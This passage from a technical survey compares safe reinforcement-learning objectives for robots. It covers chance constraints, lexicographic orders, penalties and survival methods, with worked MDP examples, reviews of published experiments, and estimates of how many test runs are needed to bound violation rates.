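| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 10 |
| B | 0.97 | 8 |
| C | 0.99 | 6 |

A ties with B on safety and beats it on reward, and B likewise ties with C on safety and beats it on reward. But C is safer than A by 0.04, so C beats A. The preference is therefore not transitive, and none of the three policies is best.

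Measuring the slack from the safest policy removes the cycle. Any policy with a satisfaction probability of at least 0.96 is then acceptable, and B is the best of these if the robot can't randomize. But the choice then depends on which policies are available. Without C, the safest policy would be B, the cutoff would be 0.94, and the robot would choose A.

A learner can also apply the tolerance to each action separately. Bozkurt and colleagues keep every action whose estimated safety value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, and prove that a small enough $\tau$, together with small enough safety rewards, recovers exactly the value-preserving actions. How small they must be depends on the unknown gaps between actions. If the tolerance is too large, small losses can add up. Suppose a robot can wait safely forever or take an action that has a 0.00001 probability of causing failure. Taking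 the action once and then waiting lowers the probability of staying safe by 0.00001, so a tolerance of 0.0001 permits the action at every step, and a robot that always takes it is certain to fail eventually. For a run of $H$ steps, a tolerance of $\sigma/H$ per step keeps the total loss within $\sigma$, but no fixed positive tolerance per step guarantees this in every model for an infinite run without discounting.

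Slack on the whole policy has a definite limit, and this limit is a familiar one. If $p^*$ is the best satisfaction probability and $\sigma$ the slack, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximize }\mathbb E_\pi[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\rho\not\models\varphi)\le 1-p^*+\sigma,$$

which is a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=1-p^*+\sigma$. Its one advantage over a limit chosen in advance is that it always has a solution, since the designer sets it relative to the safest policy.

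With a slack of 0.04, the two-route robot faces the same problem as before and again takes the bold route in 80% of runs. This choice violates both continuity and independence, whereas a strict lexicographic order violates only continuity. On its own, the bold route exceeds the limit, so the cautious route is better. Under independence, mixing 20% of the cautious route into both options should preserve that order. Instead the order reverses, because the mixture with the bold route meets the limit and earns 9.2, while the cautious route mixed with itself still earns 6. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the awkward features of constrained problems, such as the need to randomize and optimal policies that depend on the starting state, to the loss of both axioms.

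## Exact computation on known models

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute an optimal policy for each objective instead of learning it. Any difference between the computed policies is then due to the objectives or to how ties between equally good policies were broken, not to learning error.

In a made-up example small enough to solve by hand, a robot must get from the near shore of a lake to the far shore without falling into a hole. It must cross a bay and then a channel, each with a detour and a shortcut.

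| Option | Steps | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bay, detour | 30 | 0 |
| Bay, shortcut | 10 | 0.02 |
| Channel, detour | 25 | 0.01 |
| Channel, shortcut | 5 | 0.11 |

A fall happens at the last step of an option and ends the crossing. The robot can also wait on the near shore for any length of time.

### Where a run can stay forever

After building the product MDP, the planner looks for end components. An end component is a set of states with at least one permitted action in each. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and the robot can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. To find end components, the planner groups states that can all reach one another, deletes every action that might lead out of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. An end component is accepting if the robot can stay in it forever and satisfy the specification. With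 a Büchi automaton, this means the end component contains an accepting state.

The lake has three end components: the near shore (where the robot can wait), the holes (which it can't leave), and the far shore. Only the far shore is accepting. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component, so the maximum probability of satisfying the specification equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting one.

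Value iteration computes this probability. It sets $V$ to 1 in the accepting end components and 0 elsewhere, and then repeatedly applies

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{s'}P^{\otimes}(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

to the other states. At the channel, the detour gives 0.99 and the shortcut 0.89, so $V=0.99$. At the bay, the detour keeps this value and the shortcut lowers it to $0.98\times0.99=0.9702$. The best probability of arriving is therefore 0.99.

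Stopping when updates become small can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot leaves a waiting room for its goal with probability 0.001 per step. The true value is 1, but the first update raises $V$ only from 0 to 0.001. A program that stops when changes fall below 0.01 would stop there and report 0.001. Computing an upper bound as well would reveal the error, but an iteration that starts at 1 can get stuck. On the near shore of the lake, for example, waiting would keep the value at 1 forever. Merging each end component into a single state and dropping the actions that stay inside it fixes this. A linear program avoids the stopping problem. It finds the smallest nonnegative numbers $V(s)$ that equal 1 in the accepting end components and satisfy $V(s)\ge\sum_{s'}P^{\otimes}(s,a,s')V(s')$ for every action.

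A designer with a known model can also check whether policies derived from a reward satisfy the specification. Sadigh and colleagues derive one policy for each way of satisfying it. They then find the strongly connected components of the Markov chain each policy produces to determine which policies satisfy the specification with probability 1.

### A trade-off curve for the lake

If the robot also has to be quick, the planner must compare how long each option takes. The next table lists the number of steps until the robot either arrives or falls. It includes the option of jumping into the nearest hole, which takes one step.

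| Choice at the bay and the channel | Probability of a fall | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| detour, detour | 0.01 | 55 |
| shortcut, detour | 0.0298 | 34.5 |
| detour, shortcut | 0.11 | 35 |
| shortcut, shortcut | 0.1278 | 14.9 |
| jump into a hole | 1 | 1 |

Taking the shortcut only at the channel is pointless, because taking it only at the bay is both safer and faster. The other four policies are the corners of the trade-off curve, and mixtures of neighbouring policies give the points between them. Starting from the safest policy, each extra percentage point of risk saves about 10.4 steps until the risk reaches 0.0298. Each further point saves 2 steps up to a risk of 0.1278, and only 0.16 steps beyond that.

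To find the best point under a chance constraint, the planner can use occupancy measures, which are the expected numbers of times a policy takes each action in each state. Let $b_d$ and $b_s$ be these numbers for the detour and the shortcut at the bay, and $c_d$ and $c_s$ for those at the channel. With a limit of 0.05 on the probability of a fall, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad & 30b_d+10b_s+25c_d+5c_s\\ \text{subject to}\quad & b_d+b_s=1,\qquad c_d+c_s=b_d+0.98\,b_s,\\ & 0.02\,b_s+0.01\,c_d+0.11\,c_s\le 0.05,\end{aligned}$$

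with no negative numbers allowed. The two equations require the robot to leave each place as often as it arrives there. The solution is $b_s=1$, $c_d=0.778$ and $c_s=0.202$. The robot always takes the shortcut at the bay, and at the channel it takes the shortcut with probability $0.202/0.98\approx0.21$. It needs 30.5 steps on average.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), by Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis, deals with several LTL rules at once, each with its own minimum probability. In the lake example, a limit on the probability of a second kind of accident would add one more inequality to the linear program.

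### Dead ends

In planning, a dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Shortest-path planning usually assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but no policy on this lake does. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), by Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, addresses such problems.

Minimizing the expected number of steps until the run ends is the wrong criterion, because it would make the robot jump into a hole. Giving a fall an infinite penalty doesn't help, because even the safest policy falls in one run in a hundred, so every policy has the same infinite expected penalty. A planner can break this tie with a lexicographic objective, which compares arrival probabilities first and the lengths of successful runs second.

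If the planner treats a fall as a finite loss, it is again using a weighted penalty. On the lake, the robot takes both detours when the penalty is above about 1,035 steps, only the bay shortcut when it is between 200 and 1,035, and both shortcuts when it is between 16 and 200. When the penalty is below 16, the robot jumps.

The GUBS criterion, also from the planning literature, scores a run by a utility that falls as cost rises, plus a fixed bonus if the run reaches the goal. Suppose a run that arrives after $T$ steps scores $K+0.99^T$ and a run that falls scores 0. If $K=0$, this is a discounted reward for arriving, and taking both shortcuts is best. If $K$ is between about 0.69 and 5.7, the best policy takes the shortcut only at the bay, and if $K$ is larger, it takes both detours. Since $0.99^T$ never exceeds 1, no gain in speed can make up for a loss of more than $1/K$ in arrival probability.

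| Objective on the lake | Choice | Probability of a fall | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the probability of arriving | both detours, after any finite wait | 0.01 | 55 or more |
| Lexicographic: arrive, then be quick | both detours | 0.01 | 55 |
| Chance constraint, limit 0.05 | shortcut at the bay, and at the channel 21% of the time | 0.05 | 30.5 |
| Steps plus a penalty of 500 per fall | shortcut at the bay only | 0.0298 | 34.5 |
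| Steps plus a penalty of 100 per fall | both shortcuts | 0.1278 | 14.9 |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, $\gamma=0.99$ | both shortcuts | 0.1278 | 14.9 |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, $\gamma=0.9999$ | both detours | 0.01 | 55 |
| GUBS with a bonus of 1 | shortcut at the bay only | 0.0298 | 34.5 |

The policy that maximizes expected discounted reward changes at discount factors of about 0.9947 and 0.9990. A designer who picks 0.99 because it is common therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, a policy that leads to a fall in one run in eight.

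### Equally safe but far slower

In the table's first row, the number of steps has no upper limit, because only the probability of arriving counts and taking longer does not reduce it. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues measured how much this matters in Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes and walls. The robot usually moves in the direction it chooses but sometimes slips sideways, never backwards.

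They compared two policies that both reach the target with maximal probability. They computed the first with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, by maximizing only that probability. The second also minimizes the expected number of steps in successful runs. To compute it, they pruned and rescaled the model as in their method for safety, with $V$ now the maximal probability of reaching the target. In the rescaled model, the policies most likely to reach the target do so with probability 1, so an ordinary shortest-path computation applies. Storm can minimize the expected cost of reaching a target only if the robot can reach it with certainty, which the rescaling ensures.

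On their introductory map, the quicker policy takes 33.85 steps on average in successful runs and Storm's takes 345.34. Neither policy sends the robot straight to the target. At one point, a move to the right might end in a hole just below the robot. Under the quicker policy, the robot moves up, returns, and repeats this until it slips to the right. Because it never slips backwards, it can't fall into the hole while trying to move up. Under Storm's policy, the robot wanders around a 6-by-3-cell region until it leaves by chance.

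Busatto-Gaston and colleagues then generated 100 random layouts on a 10-by-10 grid. Five of the ten they list are:

| Best probability of arriving | Shortest path, ignoring slips | Expected steps, quicker policy | Expected steps, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 299.75 | 629.16 |
| 0.68 | 10 | 264.04 | 9,598.81 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 11.49 | 5,879.63 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

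Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps as the other policy in nine layouts out of ten, and at least a thousand times as many in 23% of them. These ratios depend on how Storm breaks ties, and another program might break them better. But both policies achieve the highest probability, so a designer who asks only for that could get the slower one.

With a battery limit, the difference between the policies would affect safety or success as well as speed. In the last layout, successful runs of the quicker policy average 12.89 steps, so by Markov's inequality at most 1.3% of them last longer than 1,000 steps. If the battery lasted 1,000 steps, the robot would still arrive with probability at least 0.89. The slower policy's average of 149,358 steps gives no comparable guarantee.

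### Discounted reward under a rule that must hold

In the lake example, one linear program handled both the steps and the falls because neither was discounted. A discounted task reward makes the problem harder. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, maximize a discounted reward among policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1.

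They use two occupancy measures. The first, $y_{sa}$, is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,y_{sa}$. The second, $x_{sa}$, counts visits without discounting in a copy of the product MDP with Hahn and colleagues' terminal state. They encode the rule as a constraint that the run reaches this state with probability 1. A run that fails the rule always has some chance of never jumping to the terminal state, so for a memoryless policy on the product, reaching that state with probability 1 is equivalent to satisfying the rule with probability 1. The jump probability therefore needs no tuning here.

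Both measures must come from the same policy, so the share of each action in each state has to match:

$$\frac{x_{sa}}{\sum_{a'}x_{sa'}}=\frac{y_{sa}}{\sum_{a'}y_{sa'}}.$$

This equation isn't linear, because clearing the fractions multiplies unknowns together. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid it by allowing only deterministic policies. They give each action in each state a variable that is 1 if the policy uses the action and 0 if it doesn't. At most one of these variables per state may be 1, and $x_{sa}$ and $y_{sa}$ must both be 0 if the variable for that state and action is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

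The automaton's guesses take a step in the product MDP but no time in the world, so each guess would discount every later reward by an extra factor of $\gamma$. A further correction divides those rewards by $\gamma$ to cancel the extra discount.

In the main test by Kalagarla and colleagues, a robot in a nursery must keep checking on a baby, return to its charger after each check, and never enter a danger zone. If it lingers and disturbs the baby, it must notify an adult instead. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The robot earns a reward of 10 per action in the baby's cell and 2 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. When the reward for upward moves was cut to 1, the optimal policy moved up less often on its way to the baby. This confirms that the reward affects which policy is chosen among those that satisfy the rule. The paper doesn't give the returns, however,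 so the test doesn't show how much reward the robot gives up to satisfy the rule.

They report model sizes and run times. The automaton for the nursery rule has 57 states, so the product has 57 times as many states as there are cells.

| Grid | Reward in the baby's cell | Product states | 0–1 variables | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4 | 10 | 1,140 | 4,560 | under 10 minutes |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 1,425 | 5,700 | 8.24 s |
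| 6 × 5 | 10 | 1,710 | 6,840 | 2.41 s |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 3,648 | 14,592 | 17.66 s |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 46.45 s |
| 10 × 10 | 50 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 5,092 s |

A smaller test, with 30 product states, took less than a tenth of a second.

The restriction to deterministic policies guarantees that a best policy exists, but it can greatly reduce the reward. In Bozkurt and colleagues' two-state example, random policies that tend to stay longer in the rewarding state could earn almost 100 before leaving it. A deterministic policy of the kind allowed here has to leave at once, after earning 1, because otherwise it would stay forever and break the rule. The method also needs a policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1, so the program would have no solution on the lake, where every policy has some risk of a fall. Kalagarla and colleagues leave rules whose highest achievable probability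 of satisfaction is below 1 to future work.

### The worst single step

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) ranks the policies that satisfy a temporal-logic rule, first by the largest single cost in a run and then by the sum of costs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also wanted to limit the largest single cost.

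A planner can't compute the expected maximum cost from the current state alone. Suppose a robot has already incurred a cost of 40 on one step, and the largest cost still ahead is 10 or 50 with equal probability. The final maximum is 40 or 50, which averages 45. Taking the larger of 40 and the average future maximum, 30, would wrongly give 40. Zhang and colleagues add the largest cost so far to the state, which makes value iteration correct again.

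This objective also gives the robot no incentive to finish, because after a step with a cost of 30, it can loop through steps with costs of 30 or less without raising the maximum. Zhang and colleagues set a deadline of 200 steps and assign a cost of 1,000,000 for missing it or breaking the rule.

In their grid, the robot must pass through one of two gateway cells, which cost 90 and 30. Every other cell costs 20. The first experiment uses only the maximum cost, and in the recorded run the robot goes through the lower-cost gateway, as intended. But it enters that cell five times, for a total of 150, compared with 90 for a single visit to the other gateway. The maximum ignores repeated visits, just as the satisfaction probability ignores the difference between one violation and ten in the earlier example. The second experiment adds a rule that the robot must visit certain cells in order and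 avoid another, with the sum of costs as the lower priority. The robot again uses the lower-cost gateway. Zhang and colleagues show one run for each experiment and argue, without testing it, that a policy that minimizes the sum might choose the other gateway.

The failure charge also makes the priorities less strict than they look, because it acts as a weighted penalty. Zhang and colleagues require the rule to hold with probability 1, but every move in their grid can slip, so every policy has some chance of missing the deadline. The planner minimizes an average that includes the charge. It would accept a maximum of 90 instead of 30 if this lowered the probability of failure by more than about 60 in a million, which may well be a sensible tradeoff.

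### Wrong models and large ones

The results of exact computation are only as accurate as the model. Suppose the shortcut across the bay causes a fall in 5% of crossings, not the 2% the model assumes. The policy that the linear program found for a limit of 0.05 would then lead to a fall in 7.9% of runs, and the computation would not reveal the error. Alur and colleagues' counterexamples showed that over an infinite run, even a tiny error in a probability can reverse the choice of policy.

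A planner can guard against errors in the transition probabilities by assuming that an opponent chooses them within some range, a use of stochastic games that Chatterjee and colleagues mention. The resulting game is harder to solve than an MDP, for which a linear program finds the best probability of reaching a target in polynomial time. Whether a polynomial-time method exists for the game is a long-standing open question. The designer must also choose a range that contains the true probabilities.

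The other limit is size. In the nursery, raising one reward from 10 to 50 on the 10-by-10 grid increased the run time from 46 seconds to 85 minutes without adding any states. Adding a second robot to that grid would raise the number of product states from 5,700 to 570,000, even with the same automaton. With 16 joint actions, the program would need about 9.1 million 0–1 variables. Zhang and colleagues' method also multiplies states because it tracks the steps left and the largest cost so far. With a 200-step deadline and three possible costs, each cell can correspond to up to 804 states, before accounting for the automaton.

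## Learning experiments in simulation and on robots

When nobody knows the transition probabilities, or the model is too large to solve, a designer has to train a policy by trial and error and then test it. Two trained policies can differ because of their objectives, the learning algorithm, the penalty weight, the length of training or luck, so the most informative experiments change only the objective, but few do this.

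### One rule or two

An older case study by Bozkurt and colleagues compares two ways of using satisfaction probabilities, rather than a choice between a probability and a reward. A robot moves on a 5-by-6 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1, and a move into the edge or an obstacle leaves the robot where it is. The safety rule forbids two consecutive steps in one marked cell. The task is to eventually stay in the right part of the grid for good and to keep returning to one particular cell.

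The robot has two ways across. The short way leads through the marked cell, which lies between the edge of the grid and an obstacle. If the robot slips sideways there, which has a total probability of 0.2, it stays in the cell for a second step and breaks the safety rule. The other way runs between traps that the robot can't leave once it slips in.

| Route | Safety rule holds | Task succeeds | Both |
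|---|---|---|---|
| Through the marked cell | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between the traps | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If a designer joins the two rules with "and" and maximizes the probability of the combined formula, the result is the first route, on which one run in five is unsafe. Putting safety first leads to the second route instead. The combined formula assigns zero both to a run that breaks the safety rule and to one that ends harmlessly in a trap, so maximizing its probability lowers the probability of safety by 0.2 in exchange for raising that of task success by 0.36. A reward derived from the combined formula would lead to the same choice, even if it reproduced the formula's probability exactly.

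The table gives the best achievable probabilities, which follow from the layout of the grid. Bozkurt and colleagues trained only the safety-first policy, for about 131,000 episodes of roughly 1,000 steps, on a problem with at most 270 product states. The policy took the route between the traps. After reaching the one cell with a task reward, it earned a return of about 85, below the maximum of about 88 because it takes random actions 5% of the time in six cells. The researchers do not report the number of training runs or a measured violation rate.

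The convergence theorem requires a small enough tolerance when the learner compares the safety of actions, and here the tolerance ended at 0.05. Next to the marked cell, an upward move slips into that cell with probability 0.1, which lowers the probability of staying safe by only $0.1\times0.2=0.02$. Because this difference is smaller than the tolerance, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner removes the action, but the learner correctly removed it.

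### A probability or a count, with much the same learner

A navigation experiment in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two objectives. A simulated agent crosses a square map with five obstacles and has 20 steps to get as close as possible to a goal. Its task reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. To the return, Chen and colleagues added either the probability that the whole run avoids the obstacles or the expected share of safe steps, multiplied by a weight. They trained policies with weights from 10 to 50 for the probability and from 40 to 250 for the share of steps, and tested each policy on 500 episodes from random starting points.

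At the same measured safety, the policies trained on the probability earned a higher return overall. The result was the same on a second map with one large obstacle, using 100 steps and a much simpler policy. Chen and colleagues show both results in scatter plots of return against the share of runs without a collision.

Covering a range of weights was a good choice, because a comparison at one weight each would have mixed the effect of the objective with the effect of two arbitrary weights. The test sample is modest. At a true safety of 95%, 500 episodes give an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the difference between any two neighbouring points.

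With perfect optimization, the result would be certain in advance. If a policy maximizes return plus a positive weight times satisfaction probability, no policy with at least the same satisfaction probability can have a higher return, because its total score would then be higher too. By the same argument, the policies trained on the share of safe steps would have outperformed the others if the plot had measured safety in steps. The experiment therefore shows that the learners got close enough to their optima in these two maps for the expected advantage to appear, but it can't establish which objective is better.

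Chen and colleagues also trained with a constraint that 95% of runs be safe, and let the algorithm adjust the weight. Over 250,000 episodes and five training runs, average safety settled at the required 95%. The version with a critic got there faster and with less variation. This critic had only two numbers to learn, because its designers built it as a function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, and few real tasks have a danger that is so easy to summarize.

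### When the algorithm changes too

The same paper includes a test on LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The safety rule limits its speed to 0.9 at every step of a landing that can last up to 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 200 landings. The required safety was 95%.

| Training method | Landings with no violation |
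|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, no critic | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 95.3% |

The second and third methods had similar returns, and the last method's return was close to that achieved without any constraint. Adding the critic with the objective unchanged raised safety by 2 points, while changing the objective between the second and third methods raised it by 4.3 points.

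The lower safety in the second row comes from unfinished training or from a loose limit on expected cost, so it doesn't show that such limits are too lax in general. If the limit was the strict budget from the paper's theory, it allowed an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per landing. By Boole's inequality, every policy within that budget is safe in at least 95% of landings. The trained policy was safe in only 89%, so it averaged at least 0.11 unsafe steps and exceeded its constraint. If the limit instead required 95% of steps to be safe, it allowed up to 50 unsafe steps in a full-length landing and was far weaker than the chance constraint. The best policy under the strict budget would have been safe enough, but would probably have earned less reward.

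A third test, on two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, changes both the algorithm and the objective. The two baselines use DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous control, one with an expected-cost constraint and one without.

| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety (%) | Car: return | Car: safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 14.79 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
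| DDPG, expected-cost constraint | 5.63 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 6.76 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

Chen and colleagues explain the better results in the last row with their theorem that the chance constraint permits a higher reward than the strict budget. But the theorem compares the best achievable rewards, and different algorithms may fall short of those rewards by very different amounts.

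The spreads for the car are also odd. In the first row, the spread of 39.94 is exactly half of 79.88, as it would be if a fifth of the trials scored 0 and the rest all scored about 99.85. The second row fits a tenth of the trials scoring 0 and the rest about 99.3. If so, the three methods were about equally safe in most trials, and the ranking reflects a few complete failures. With ten training runs per method, a tenth of the trials could be a single run that went wrong.

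### A survival method on a cost benchmark

Newer work adds objectives that lie between the two. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat each violation as a chance that the run ends. When a step has a violation of size $c$, the learner multiplies that step's reward, and the weight of everything after it, by $e^{-\lambda c}$. A violation therefore makes the future worth less. The survival probability of a policy is

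$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{-\lambda C_T}\big],$$

where $C_T$ is the total size of the violations up to the random stopping time $T$ that corresponds to the discount factor.

The value of $\lambda$ determines what the survival probability measures. If $\lambda$ is very large, any violation reduces the exponential to almost zero, so the survival probability becomes the probability of no violation before the random stop. If $\lambda$ is very small, the survival probability is approximately $1-\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[C_T]$, so maximizing it means minimizing expected cost.

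In between, policies that behave very differently can have the same score. With $\lambda=0.2$, a policy with a total violation of 5 in every run has a survival probability of $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. A policy with no violation in 37% of runs and a total of 1,000 in the others has the same survival probability, although its expected total is 632. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays fixed. They also identify a case in which one of these quantities determines the other, but it requires the accumulated violation at the random stop to be exponentially distributed.

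Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with an expected-cost budget of 25 per episode. A policy passes if its average total cost is within the budget, even if it violates the rule in every episode. The benchmark therefore measures a quantity that a survival method doesn't control directly. The comparison included one unconstrained learner and four learners built for constraints. They first checked which policies met the budget, then compared the returns of those that did.

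Across the eight tasks, one of the two variants had the best balance of return and cost, and both had much lower costs than the unconstrained learner. The second variant could get higher returns but varied more between training runs. Results were less consistent on individual tasks. On CarButton, the second variant with a fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward. On PointGoal, neither variant met the budget after a million steps. After three million, the second variant did, with a return of 18.1 ± 3.3 and a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. The objective was the same at both points, so the earlier failure was partly due to too little training. Someone who saw only the results at a million steps would have wrongly attributed it to the survival objective. Even after three million steps, the average cost was only 1.7 below the limit, with a spread of 11.4, so not every run can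 have been comfortably within the budget.

Milosevic and colleagues used the exponential condition to predict where survival and expected cost should agree. They measured how violations accumulate under unconstrained policies and found the closest fit in two locomotion tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, a clear mismatch in CarButton, and an inconclusive result in PointGoal. The prediction did well on CarButton, but it depends on violations accumulating in much the same way after constrained training as before, which the constraint is meant to change.

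Their main application is walking with simulated muscles, where limits on speed, ground force and joint torque describe a healthy gait and there is no natural budget for exceeding them. They trained three models of the human body, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, three times each for 100 million steps. They measured success by how much of the gait cycle stayed close to recorded human movement.

| Model | Survival method | Specialized gait method |
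|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

These are the best of about 500 checkpoints for each method, and the differences are small. A side test on the 22-muscle model bears more directly on the choice of objective. When Milosevic and colleagues based the updates only on the survival estimate, without the task reward, measured survival did not increase and the task return fell. Maximizing only survival can't reduce survival for an exact optimizer, but a learner can fail to increase it because the missing task reward, which here favours low effort, may also guide the learner towards stable walking.

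### A learner with an override

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, maximizes reward while keeping the probability of a safety violation below a limit $\varepsilon$. It enforces this limit by checking each action the task policy proposes, rather than relying on the objective alone. It trains this task policy alongside a backup policy that is as safe as possible. The check estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability isn't below a threshold, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

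The backup policy learns with eventual discounting, the remedy Voloshin and colleagues proposed for patrols, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. The thresholds for all steps must add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so in episodes of $T$ steps the designer can set each one to $\varepsilon/T$. In the media-streaming test problem, with 40 steps and a limit of 0.04, that gives 0.001 per step.

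Equal thresholds keep total risk within the overall limit but can leave much of that limit unused. If the robot with two routes had a limit of 0.06 and 40 steps, the chance constraint would let it always take the bold route, whose violation probability is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.0015 per step, the override would block that route, because all of its risk comes from one decision. The method is better suited to tasks in which risk builds up gradually than to tasks with one dangerous choice.

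Goodall and Belardinelli describe three versions of their method, which differ in what the agent knows. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the safety guarantee holds from the start of training. If it has to estimate them, or estimates the risk directly without a model, the guarantees are statistical or hold in the limit. They report that on small problems the method behaved as their theory predicts, while comparable methods couldn't reliably satisfy the constraint while doing well on the task. On larger problems such as Atari games, they combined it with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and report good returns and fewer violations than similar methods.

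These experiments compare complete systems. RECREG differs from its competitors in its constraint, its learning method and its ability to override actions, and the override alone could explain fewer violations. The media-streaming test used only one weight for the weighted-penalty method, so a poor result would apply only to that weight.

### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues transferred learned policies from simulation to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. When walking, it had to keep its hips at least 0.67 m above the ground, its body close to upright and its weight over its feet. When crawling, it had to keep its hips and head below 0.2 m. The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds and stay at least 0.1 m away from obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The permitted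 violation probability was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

The robots trained on the discounted count of unsafe steps instead of the chance constraint, which gives only one result per run and may be too sparse a signal. The tests measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. Training therefore used an expected cost and testing used a probability, the reverse of Safety Gymnasium.

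All simulated results are averages over five training runs, which Mestres and colleagues present as learning curves. Their method had far fewer violations than PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, at a similar task reward. For the humanoid, that version of PPO optimized the task reward alone, so the difference mostly confirms that a robot does better on safety when training takes safety into account. The squatting task has a more demanding set of comparisons:

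| Compared with | Safety of the new method | Task performance of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | better | similar |
| CPO, a standard method for expected-cost constraints | better | better |
| PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty | better | very similar |
| PPO with a fixed, well-chosen penalty | similar | similar |

The last row matters most for the choice of objective. An ordinary weighted penalty did about as well as the constrained method on both counts, provided its weight was right. Mestres and colleagues say that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it's unclear how to find it in advance. On this evidence, the advantage of the constraint is that it needs less tuning, since the penalty could lead to much the same behaviour.

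The drone comparison supports this only in part. PPO did have safety penalties in that experiment, and it earned more reward but also had more violations. Larger penalties made its training unstable, though Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. Their method has no penalty weight, and they say its settings needed little tuning in this experiment. However, the setting that controls how quickly an excess of violations must shrink was 5,000 times larger for the drone (0.1) than for the humanoid (0.00002).

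They admit that the gap between their theorems and their implementation goes beyond the number of sampled runs. The experiments don't meet the condition on step size, and the estimates have biases that nobody has bounded tightly. The number of runs also falls far short. The earlier example required about 209,000 complete runs per update, but each update in the squatting and crawling tasks used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each. That makes 98,304 steps, about the number in 197 complete episodes.

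Those 24 steps also last less than half a second. When the algorithm estimates how the policy should change, it adds up safety costs only to the end of each such segment. If an action causes the robot to lose its balance a second later, the estimate for that action doesn't include the resulting cost. The violation rates in simulation were still low, but the guarantee doesn't apply, so they must reflect how well the method works in practice.

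The policies worked on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues do not report the number of trials for either robot, so the hardware tests establish that the behaviour transfers but not its violation probability.

### How many runs it takes

For a limit of 10%, a hardware test would have been cheap. If a policy's violation probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all free of violations with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no violation can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this is below 0.05. So

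$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}.$$

| Violation probability to rule out | Runs needed, all without a violation | Time at 10 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 347 days |

Even 300 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of just under 1%. A single violation raises the number of runs needed to establish the same bound, and runs are expensive if the robot breaks when it falls.

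Comparing two objectives takes more runs than checking one policy. If one policy violates a rule in 1% of runs and another in 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the tester needs about 23,500 runs of each. Experiments with a few hundred test episodes can therefore distinguish between objectives only when violations are common, as they were on LunarLander. Tests of this size would probably not detect a twofold difference in violation rates in the settings where safety matters most.

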